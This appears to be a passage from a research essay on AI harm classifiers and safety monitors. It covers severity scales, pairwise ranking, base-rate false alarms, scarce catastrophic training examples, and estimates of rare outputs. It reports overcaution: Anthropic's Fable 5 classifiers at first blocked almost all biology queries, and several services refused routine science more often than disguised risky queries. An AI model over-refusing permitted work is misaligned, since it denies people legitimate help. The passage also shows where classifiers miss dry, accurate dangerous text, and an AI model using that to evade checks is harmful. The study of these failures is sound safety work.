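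*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether confidence can replace severity labels. Its benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, each labeled benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A strict platform would block everything above benign, a moderate one everything above low, and a loose one only high and extreme. If confidence measured severity, a developer could serve all three platforms with one classifier by changing its threshold.

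Thresholding a classifier's confidence often worked badly, even though Ding and colleagues chose the best threshold for each platform on separate data. Under the loose rule, WildGuard's F1 on prompts was 59.2, compared with 78.3 for FlexGuard, which they had trained on severity scores. Under the strict rule, LlamaGuard3's F1 was 66.67 on both prompts and responses, the same score a system would get by flagging every item, since half of the items are benign.

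The share of items to be blocked falls from a half under the strict rules to a quarter under the loose ones, and F1 tends to fall with it, so comparing systems under the same rules is safer. Ding and colleagues did this by training one base model in several ways and averaging each version's F1 over the three rules.

| What the model learned from | Prompts | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
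| Random scores, high for unsafe texts and low for safe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Severity scores from a language-model judge, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| The same scores, with reinforcement learning added | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The random scores are a useful control because they gave the model a continuous scale to learn without any new information about severity. The model's results did not improve with random scores, but they improved greatly with the judge's severity scores. This is good evidence that a classifier fails to measure severity because its labels lack that information, and that it can learn a severity scale when the labels provide one.

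It is less clear whether a severity scale learned from one team's labels carries over to another's. Ding and colleagues also ran BingoGuard on their benchmark, using its predicted levels in place of confidence. On responses it averaged 76.59, almost the same as the 76.61 for Qwen3Guard, which used its ordinary confidence with adjusted thresholds.

### What the levels contain

BingoGuard's score of 78.4 measures how well a model reproduces Yin and colleagues' severity levels. Whether the score also shows that a model can estimate severity depends on what those levels contain.

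The seven guiding dimensions cover whether an answer is educational or malicious, whether it discusses, instructs or endorses, whether it affects individuals or groups, how far the harm depends on context, how objective the answer is, what attitude it takes to the harm, and how graphic it is. Only the dimension of individuals versus groups concerns the scale of the harm, and it does not distinguish a small group from a whole population. No dimension covers whether the instructions are correct or hard to find elsewhere. Most of the other six describe tone, style and detail, which a classifier can pick up from the wording of a text.

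Under one rule, annotators should choose the lowest severity level that fits when an answer has many possible readings in different contexts. This underrates catastrophic outputs that look ordinary. For example, a dry correction to a laboratory step usually has an innocent reading, so it would get a low level however much it might help someone build a weapon.

Level 4 also covers much more than catastrophic outputs. For profanity, it includes insults aimed at an identity group, and for intellectual property, it includes uncited passages from books or song lyrics. For weapons, it includes both detailed instructions for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and mere excitement about extreme weapons. The general definition for weapons pairs instructions with "a positive and encouraging attitude", so it is unclear which level a neutral but working protocol should receive.

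BingoGuard could also have earned part of its score by recognising writing style rather than severity. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write answers at a particular level, then labelled each training answer with the level of the model that wrote it, without checking the labels one by one. Those models had learned from the same pool of rewritten answers that supplied the test set. Some of the published examples make reliance on style plausible, because the level 4 answers read like cheerful advertising and the level 1 answers like lectures. The good result on human-checked labels doesn't remove this doubt, since the test answers could share the same styles.

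Only 118 of the 16,722 answers in BingoGuard's main training set for judging responses concern weapons of any kind, including guns. The scarcity of catastrophic examples is a problem for any severity scale of this kind.

FlexGuard has similar limits. Its scoring guide relies on trigger words, the completeness of the instructions and the share of the text devoted to the risky theme. In a showcase example, someone asks how to cause a person as much pain as possible, and the answer suggests waterboarding, electric shocks and an hour in a windowless room. FlexGuard scored it 94 out of 100, which leaves six points for everything worse, including help with killing a million people. Of the 94 points, 80 were for highly detailed violence, 8 for its concentration, 3 for the range of methods and historical context, and 3 because violence filled at least half the answer.

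Ding and colleagues also adjusted the training scores to fit the data's existing safe/unsafe labels. Texts labelled safe had to score between 0 and 40, and texts labelled unsafe between 40 and 100. This improved agreement with human annotators on ordinary content. But if the original annotators had missed the danger in a technical answer, even a perfect judge could not have scored it above 40.

### Ranking by comparison

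Annotators may find it hard to decide whether a text is level 3 or level 4, but easier to say which of two texts is worse. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method from statistics, turns many such choices into one ranking. It gives each text a strength s and assumes that

probability that judges pick i as worse than j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose judges compare a scam email, a guide to burglary and a guide to arson in pairs, 20 times per pair, with these invented results.

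| Pair | Result | Probability from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary against scam | Burglary worse 15 times | 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 |
| Arson against burglary | Arson worse 15 times | 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75 |
| Arson against scam | Arson worse 18 times | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 |

Strengths of 1 for the scam, 3 for the burglary guide and 9 for the arson guide fit all three results exactly. The first two rows would have been enough to predict the last one, which is why the method can rank hundreds of texts without comparing every pair.

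Developers can train a classifier on comparisons too. If s = e^z, the probability above becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(zᵢ − zⱼ)))

which is the sigmoid function again, applied to the difference between two raw scores. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability for the text that the judges picked. Training then pushes a weapon protocol above an insult whenever judges rank them that way, although both would have the same safe/unsafe label. Comparison therefore repairs the flaw in the original loss function.

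Strengths fitted to judges' pairwise comparisons reflect how often judges pick each text as the worse one, not the size of the harm. If judges pick an arson guide as worse than a burglary guide three times as often as the reverse, the arson guide's strength is three times the burglary guide's, even if arson doesn't do three times the damage. If judges always picked a text as the worse one, its best-fitting strength would grow without limit, whether it could help kill a hundred people or a million. The gap between two strengths is a kind of confidence because it measures how reliably judges tell the texts apart.

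Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran an early large test of comparing texts in pairs. It was a contest with an entry deadline in January 2022, described in San José State University's notice *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. Entrants had to score about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the organisers compared the scores with human rankings of pairs. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), which tested several kinds of model on the contest data, attributes the move away from fixed labels to the fact that it is often hard to say whether a comment is toxic in absolute terms. The contest mainly ranked offensiveness, and an ordinary reader's reaction is close to a direct measure of that, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a technical text would work.

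### Stable rankings that may be wrong

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared passages from rulings of Switzerland's highest court to rank them by severity. They wanted to test whether language models would refuse to translate or summarise the most severe ones. From more than 15,000 documents, they kept long paragraphs containing at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 extracts.

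Three language models then judged which of two extracts described more severe harm. Each judge saw every chosen pair in both orders and abstained if its answer changed with the order. The 648 extracts form 209,628 possible pairs, but the team scheduled only about 12 comparisons per extract and used the Bradley–Terry model to infer the rest. They kept the 100 extracts ranked most severe.

The judges' rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.73. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two judges would put about 86% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Wuhrmann and colleagues present this figure under the heading "construct validity", a term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. But agreement between judges shows reliability, not validity, because judges can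 agree and still all be wrong in the same way.

The judges could also be expected to agree because they all used the same rubric. It gave the most weight to explicit and graphic detail, and the least to the number of victims and how badly they were harmed. Of the top 100 extracts, 89 were classified as sexual content and minors, and 11 as physical violence. The ranking suits a study of refusals, since graphic passages are most likely to trigger a model's safeguards. But it could easily be a poor measure of total harm, because a clinical account of many deaths might rank below a graphic account of one assault. Filtering with the list of obscene words could have removed the clinical account before the ranking began. The team also did not check the judges' ratings against those of human experts.

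Ding and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human severity labels on 1,000 texts and found a Kendall's tau of 0.73 for prompts and 0.72 for responses. This is stronger evidence than agreement among models, but the people used the same kind of rubric as the judge. If a rubric underrates the severity of a dry, accurate answer, a person and a model that follow it carefully will both underrate it.

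Suppose three judges compare a bloodthirsty threat with no method, a vivid description of a stabbing, and a correct answer to a technical problem in making a weapon. If the judges all go by how disturbing the text is, they will rank the threat first and the technical answer last. Their rankings will agree perfectly (a Kendall's tau of 1), but the only text that could contribute to mass deaths will be at the bottom. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this error, because the judges would still be ranking by how disturbing the text is.

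## How low base rates produce false alarms

Most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it almost always scores catastrophic outputs above harmless ones. Catastrophic outputs are so rare that even a tiny error rate on all other outputs produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 of 100 million exchanges with a model are catastrophic. A classifier screens all 100 million with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

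| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,990 |

Only 9.5 of roughly 100,000 alarms are true, so precision is about 0.01%, or one in 10,500. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate (1 in 10 million), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Precision reaches one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal. Because 1 − π is almost exactly 1, this happens when

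f ≈ πr = 0.000000095

The false-positive rate would have to be close to one in ten million, about 10,000 times lower than in the example. Perfect recall would only raise precision from 0.0095% to 0.0100%.

The base rate in this example is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one. The closest evidence comes from an accidental failure reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the other 62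 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

At the example's base rate, 133 million exchanges would include about 13 catastrophic ones. Finding none suggests a lower rate among these contractors, if Sonnet 5 would have caught such exchanges, though the public may behave differently. If the true rate is lower, the example classifier's precision is even worse. At a rate of one in 100 million, it would be about 0.001%.

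The same search also gives some reason for optimism. Even if all 62 remaining alarms were false, the false-alarm rate would be only one per two million exchanges, about five times the rate needed for a precision of one half in the example. But nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges the search missed, and a search of old transcripts can be slower than a classifier that has to block answers in real time.

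### The argument's origin in computer security

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A conference version appeared in 1999, and Axelsson credits the underlying idea to earlier work by Matthews.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000, which is 200 times higher than in the example above. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught 70% of intrusions with the same false-positive rate, 58% would be true. If it caught every intrusion but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true.

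Axelsson worried mainly about the person responding to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. An expert who spent five minutes on each alarm from the 100 million exchanges would need more than 8,000 hours to find nine or ten real cases. But ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out.

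Automatic blocking avoids the need for a human reader, but it shifts the cost to the users whose harmless requests the company blocks.

### Why test scores hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is close to useless when the base rate is this low. A program that never flags anything is 99.99999% accurate, which is higher than the 99.9% accuracy of the classifier in the example.

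The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is misleading in a less obvious way, because the base rate has no effect on it. The ROC curve plots recall, which is a share of the harmful texts, against the false-positive rate, which is a share of the harmless ones, at every possible threshold. Neither share depends on how common harmful texts are. The area under the curve is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

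The AUROC also gives the same weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below one in ten million take up one ten-millionth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a classifier could miss every catastrophic output at those rates and still have an AUROC close to 100%.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it writes, and uses them mainly to detect requests for help with CBRN weapons. An existing probe already had an AUROC of 97.40%. The paper's new method raised this by less than one percentage point but improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%. Even a 1% rate would mean a million false alarms in the 100 million exchanges.

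A high precision on a test set can be just as misleading. One of He and colleagues' test sets combines about 7,000 harmful exchanges with 11,000 harmless ones. The classifier from the worked example would flag 6,650 of the harmful exchanges and 11 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.8%. The same classifier's precision in deployment would be 0.01%. Bayes' rule in terms of odds makes the conversion easy:

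odds that an alarm is true = π / (1 − π) × r / f

For this classifier, r / f is 950, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 950. In the test set, the odds rise from 7:11 to about 600:1. In deployment, they rise from 1:10,000,000 to about 1:10,500.

This conversion assumes that the false-positive rate is the same in deployment, which may be too optimistic. The 11,000 harmless exchanges came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and a microbiologist's questions are probably harder to tell apart from an attacker's. According to He and colleagues, experts and attackers use many of the same terms, and a few high-scoring words often determined an earlier probe's result. Developers had already added plenty of harmless expert text to the training data without eliminating these false alarms. The new method averages the scores of the eight most suspicious stretches of text, so that one alarming term counts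 for less.

### What moving the threshold costs

The table below compares four thresholds. The recall and false-positive rates are invented, and the other columns show the results of applying them to the same 100 million exchanges.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Catastrophic exchanges missed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 99% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
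| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.00001% | 10 | 7 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold to catch the last few cases produces many false alarms. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 2.5 more catastrophic exchanges and adds 99,000 false alarms, or about 40,000 per extra case. Moving from low to very low adds more than two million false alarms per extra case.

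False alarms also mostly affect a small group of users. If biology questions make up 1% of traffic and cause all the false alarms, a classifier with an overall false-positive rate of only 0.1% would block one harmless biology question in ten.

Looking at accounts instead of single exchanges could help, because someone building a weapon would probably need dozens of queries and would set off many alarms on one account. But a virologist would also accumulate alarms, because the same vocabulary would set off the classifier repeatedly.

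Moving the threshold also works only if the classifier ranks exchanges in roughly the right order. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* casts doubt on this. In an earlier test, LatchBio found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific queries more often than test queries with a hidden biosecurity risk. If a classifier scores exchanges in that order, raising the threshold lets the dangerous queries through first. LatchBio could not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the services' other safeguards, so the classifiers may not be the main cause of this pattern.

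A better system can reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, although this result is for the models' own responses, not a separate classifier.

### Figures from deployed systems

Published figures for biology and chemistry classifiers are hard to compare because developers measure different things. Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, an absolute rate measured over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, 100 million exchanges would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

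Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It wrote in the model's system card that it had prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers at first blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model.

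In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests across its products, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5.

The 85% is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many harmless biology questions the classifier still blocks. An 85% cut would leave 13.5% of them blocked if the classifier had blocked 90% at launch, or 7.5% if it had blocked 50%. It also doesn't show whether the new version misses more of the dangerous requests, though Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

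The definition of a false positive matters as much as the number. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content falls outside the classifier's intended scope. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are within that scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question counts as correct. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

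Dual-use biology is far more common than catastrophic outputs, so a classifier that blocks dual-use biology can be fairly precise. If only catastrophic outputs counted as true positives, almost all of those blocks would be false alarms.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A false alarm may waste a few minutes, while a pandemic can kill millions of people, so one could reasonably argue that 10,000 false alarms for each true one are well worth accepting.

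Let p be the probability that an exchange is catastrophic, L the expected loss from letting a catastrophic exchange through, and c the cost of a flag. Letting an exchange through costs pL on average. Flagging it costs c, assuming that the flag prevents the loss. A company should therefore flag an exchange when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

A classifier with low precision can therefore still be useful. If L is large enough, a company should flag even exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. But L is only the added expected harm, (p₁ − p₀) × m, not the full harm of a pandemic.

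The loss from a pandemic is easier to estimate than the added chance of one. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. The table below uses $10 trillion for m, which excludes any monetary value for the deaths, and $10 for c. The added chance is unknown, so the table uses four possible values.

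| Added chance of a pandemic from one missed output | L | Flag if p is above | Best policy in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | Block every exchange |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10 million | Block flagged exchanges |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | Block flagged exchanges |
| 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Switch the classifier off |

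In the example, a flagged exchange has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being catastrophic, and an unflagged one has about a 1 in 200 million chance. All exchanges in the first row are too dangerous to allow, even if unflagged, while none in the last row are worth blocking, even if flagged.

Blocking the flagged exchanges is the best policy if L is between about $100,000 and $2 billion. That range is wide enough to make a strong case for tolerating false alarms. But the uncertainty about L could easily be wider, since nobody has good evidence on how often one answer would turn what would have been a failed attack into a pandemic.

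The cost of a flag is also uncertain. If one block in a million delayed a medical advance worth $1 billion, that would add $1,000 to the average cost. L would then have to exceed about $10 million, a hundred times the earlier threshold, to justify blocking the flagged exchanges. In its plans for managing the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic warns that blocking all the relevant uses could have "serious costs to society" by slowing beneficial research, and says it is unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test.

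Companies can make false alarms less disruptive. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of leaving the user with nothing, and a second check on flagged exchanges could clear many harmless ones. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted users also help. The February report mentions up to 10,000 exemptions for one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users, not counting government users with security clearance.

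The calculation used the same L for every catastrophic output. But the threshold should be very different for help with a weapon that could kill a hundred people than for help with one that could kill a million, so a company applying the rule would need to estimate severity as well as probability. The probability estimate would also have to be accurate at very small values. In the third row of the table, the company should flag anything with a probability above 1 in 100,000, and an error of one percentage point is a thousand times larger than that threshold.

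## Training and testing on very few catastrophic examples

To learn a severity scale, a classifier needs labels that record severity and examples from every part of the scale. Catastrophic examples are so scarce that developers struggle both to train a classifier on them and to test whether the training worked.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Training lowers the average penalty over all examples, so common harms dominate it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 harmful texts and labels each with a power of ten for the deaths it could contribute to, from 0 for one death to 6 for a million. Only 20 texts have the label 6, and the classifier predicts 2 for all of them, confusing a million deaths with a hundred. With a squared-error penalty, these mistakes add

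20 × (6 − 2)² / 100,000 = 0.0032

to the average. Reducing the average squared error on the other texts from 0.50 to 0.49 would lower the overall penalty by about 0.01, three times as much as correcting all 20 catastrophic mistakes.

A large model may be able to fit 20 unusual texts without getting worse at the rest. But it could do that by memorising them, which would not help it estimate the severity of a new catastrophic text.

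That next text may also be worse than anything in the training data, so the classifier has to extrapolate. If it has learned to judge severity by tone, as BingoGuard may have, it would give a low score to a terse, accurate answer about a weapon deadlier than any in the data. A scale with a fixed top level also cannot rank a new extreme above the old ones.

Reweighting makes each catastrophic example count for more in the average. The cost is that the result depends heavily on a few texts, which a standard formula for effective sample size makes visible:

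effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 10 catastrophic texts have a weight of 1,000 and 99,990 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1,200, so averages over the weighted data are roughly as noisy as averages over 1,200 equally weighted texts. One wrong label among the 10 catastrophic texts counts as much as 1,000 wrong labels among the others.

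Oversampling repeats the rare examples instead and has much the same effect, but neither method adds new ones. When Mishra and colleagues raised harmful pairs to a fifth of their training data, each pair had to appear about seven times. To reach the same share, ten catastrophic texts among 100,000 would each have to appear about 2,500 times.

Active learning can find new examples. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled texts, people label the ones with the most uncertain scores, and the developer retrains it with the new labels. This is much more efficient than labelling at random. With 10 catastrophic exchanges in 100 million, as in the earlier base-rate example, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of containing one.

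Active learning finds only texts that the current classifier already scores as borderline. If a dangerous but dry technical correction gets a score of 0.01, nobody will look at it. The method also cannot find a kind of danger that is absent from the pool of unlabelled texts, and it needs labellers who can recognise the danger.

### The record of real incidents

Real disasters could supply some severe examples, but the public record contains few. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* defines the severity scale, which has five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic in each of 13 categories. Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that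 type.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. An older summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, counted only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level.

Even the ten worst financial cases would be little use for training a classifier to rank the severity of outputs that assist with weapons. They involve a different kind of harm, and an incident report is a description of what happened, not the text a model produced.

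The ratings are also uncertain. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in spot-checks of an early version of the tool, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. But high overall agreement is easy to reach when most incidents are mild. A tool that rated every incident 1 would match 78% of the direct financial ratings and miss all ten of the worst cases.

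The shortage of severe cases can distort a statistic meant to help set priorities. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly incidents are spread across severity levels in ten categories. Environmental harm had the highest value, probably because nearly all its incidents are at the lowest level. The researchers warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity.

The database relies on voluntary reports, so it probably misses some serious incidents. Anthropic found no solid real-world statistics for weapons.

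### How little a small test can show

Suppose a classifier catches all 30 catastrophic examples in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

The exact bounds are slightly lower when n is small.

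| Catastrophic examples, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A classifier that catches all 30 catastrophic examples in a test could still miss almost one in ten catastrophic outputs. If it misses one of the 30, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 15%.

The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same population as the outputs the classifier will score. Thirty paraphrases of one protocol are closer to one example than to thirty. Testing a severity scale takes more examples than testing detection, because each level needs its own. If a developer divides 30 examples equally among five levels and the classifier gets all six at the top level right, the upper bound on its miss rate at that level is still 39%.

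The same formula applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below one in ten million, a developer would need to test it on about 30 million harmless texts without a false alarm. A company with heavy traffic can collect that many harmless texts, but not nearly as many catastrophic ones.

Rankings are difficult to test for another reason, which is that the usual statistics give every item the same importance. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n items:

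ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 texts by severity. It puts the worst text at rank 501 and all the others in the correct order. The worst text has d = 500, and its square is 250,000. The 500 texts that moved up to fill the gap each have d = 1, which adds another 500. The correlation is

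ρ = 1 − 6 × 250,500 / 999,999,000 ≈ 0.998

If the classifier had put the worst text last, the correlation would still be 0.994. The actual value of 0.998 therefore doesn't show that the classifier ranked that text correctly, though almost any reader would take it as proof of an excellent ranking.

If a classifier ranks the worst text outside its top 500, an expert who reads only those 500 could miss almost all of the potential harm. For example, if the worst text could help kill a million people and each of the others could help kill one, the expert would have covered only about 0.05% of the potential deaths.

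A developer could instead report where the classifier ranked the worst texts, or what share of the total potential harm was in its 10 or 100 top-ranked texts. These measures would expose the mistake, but they depend on very few texts. A score based on the single worst text has a sample size of one, so replacing that text could change the score completely.

### Examples generated from written rules

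Developers can get around the shortage by having language models write dangerous examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Anthropic started with a "constitution", an ordinary-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while restricted content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

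A model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes queries for each kind of content, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software and language models translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the results. The developers also add ordinary harmless texts from other sources. When a new threat appears, they can add a rule and generate new data without waiting for real examples.

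Translating and paraphrasing examples makes a classifier less dependent on particular words, but it adds little information about danger because 50 versions of one answer still describe the same method.

Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations to test how the classifiers affected ordinary users. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured the successor system's refusals across production traffic in the first week after deployment. The production version had a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries.

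Developers can estimate a classifier's false alarm rate well from real traffic because harmless conversations are plentiful. But the traffic contains few or no known catastrophic outputs, so to estimate what share of them a classifier catches, developers have to rely on examples they wrote or generated themselves.

### A nuclear classifier built with government experts

Anthropic developed its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with expert help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, and from national laboratories.

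According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic tests. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

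The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

With no false alarms, all the errors were misses, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8% / 5.2%). In a set of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 harmful and 80 harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts gives a 95% upper bound of almost 4% on the false-alarm rate, which is far too high to show that a classifier would rarely flag legitimate discussions in real traffic. The result could also be too optimistic if some of the final test prompts had already guided the refinements.

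Anthropic later deployed the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons when the Middle East was in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless discussions of current events. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate or a catch rate for real traffic.

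The NNSA's involvement makes these examples more credible than ones based only on a language model's knowledge. But some information was classified, so the agency could share only indicators that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. If the withheld information included the most dangerous details, the test may have been weakest for the most severe outputs. The classifier separates worrying conversations from harmless ones but doesn't rank the worrying ones by severity, so its 94.8% score measures only detection.

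### Danger or the generator's idea of it

When a developer tests a classifier on synthetic examples, the result applies to the kinds of danger that the generator wrote about. In a made-up case, a generator covers routes to a weapon that account for 80% of real dangerous outputs. The classifier catches 99% of outputs about those routes but only 10% of outputs about the others. Its true recall is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.812

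The synthetic test would give 99%. A test set a hundred times larger would give a more precise estimate of 99%, with no sign that the true figure is 81%.

Synthetic texts may also contain technical errors. A generator asked for a harmful answer may write a confident-sounding protocol that would not work, and the text still gets the label "harmful". That label may be acceptable for enforcing a rule against attempts to give such help, but it is much worse for estimating severity, because the classifier learns to give working and non-working instructions the same score. If the generator has less relevant knowledge than the model whose answers the classifier will check, it may be unable to write the most dangerous examples.

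Synthetic examples are still worth using, because developers often have no other catastrophic examples and written rules can cover harms that have never happened. They also make useful tests, since a classifier that misses obvious synthetic cases is unlikely to do well on subtle real ones. A good result is weaker evidence, but it at least shows that the classifier handles the threats its developers thought of.

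Developers could make these tests harder by leaving a whole kind of danger out of the training data, for instance by training a classifier without any examples about toxins and then testing it on toxins. They could also remove the top severity level from the training data and check whether the classifier ranks texts at that level above everything it has seen. This would directly test extrapolation, although a classifier that succeeds with one missing level might still fail with the next. Different experts could also write the training and test examples, so that the two sets are less likely to have the same omissions.

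### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

Researchers can also respond to scarcity by estimating the chance of a rare output before it happens. If each of a million answers has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. A test of a few thousand answers would probably find none.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem by asking how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular token (a word or part of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

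One of their methods was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a changed distribution q that makes the rare event more common than under the original distribution p. It then corrects for the change:

estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If importance sampling makes an input 100,000 times as likely, an event on that input counts as 1/100,000. Wu and Hilton also fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

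Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the frequencies to account for the change. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

A single answer to each test question can miss rare harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions. When the model answered each question once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Simple rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

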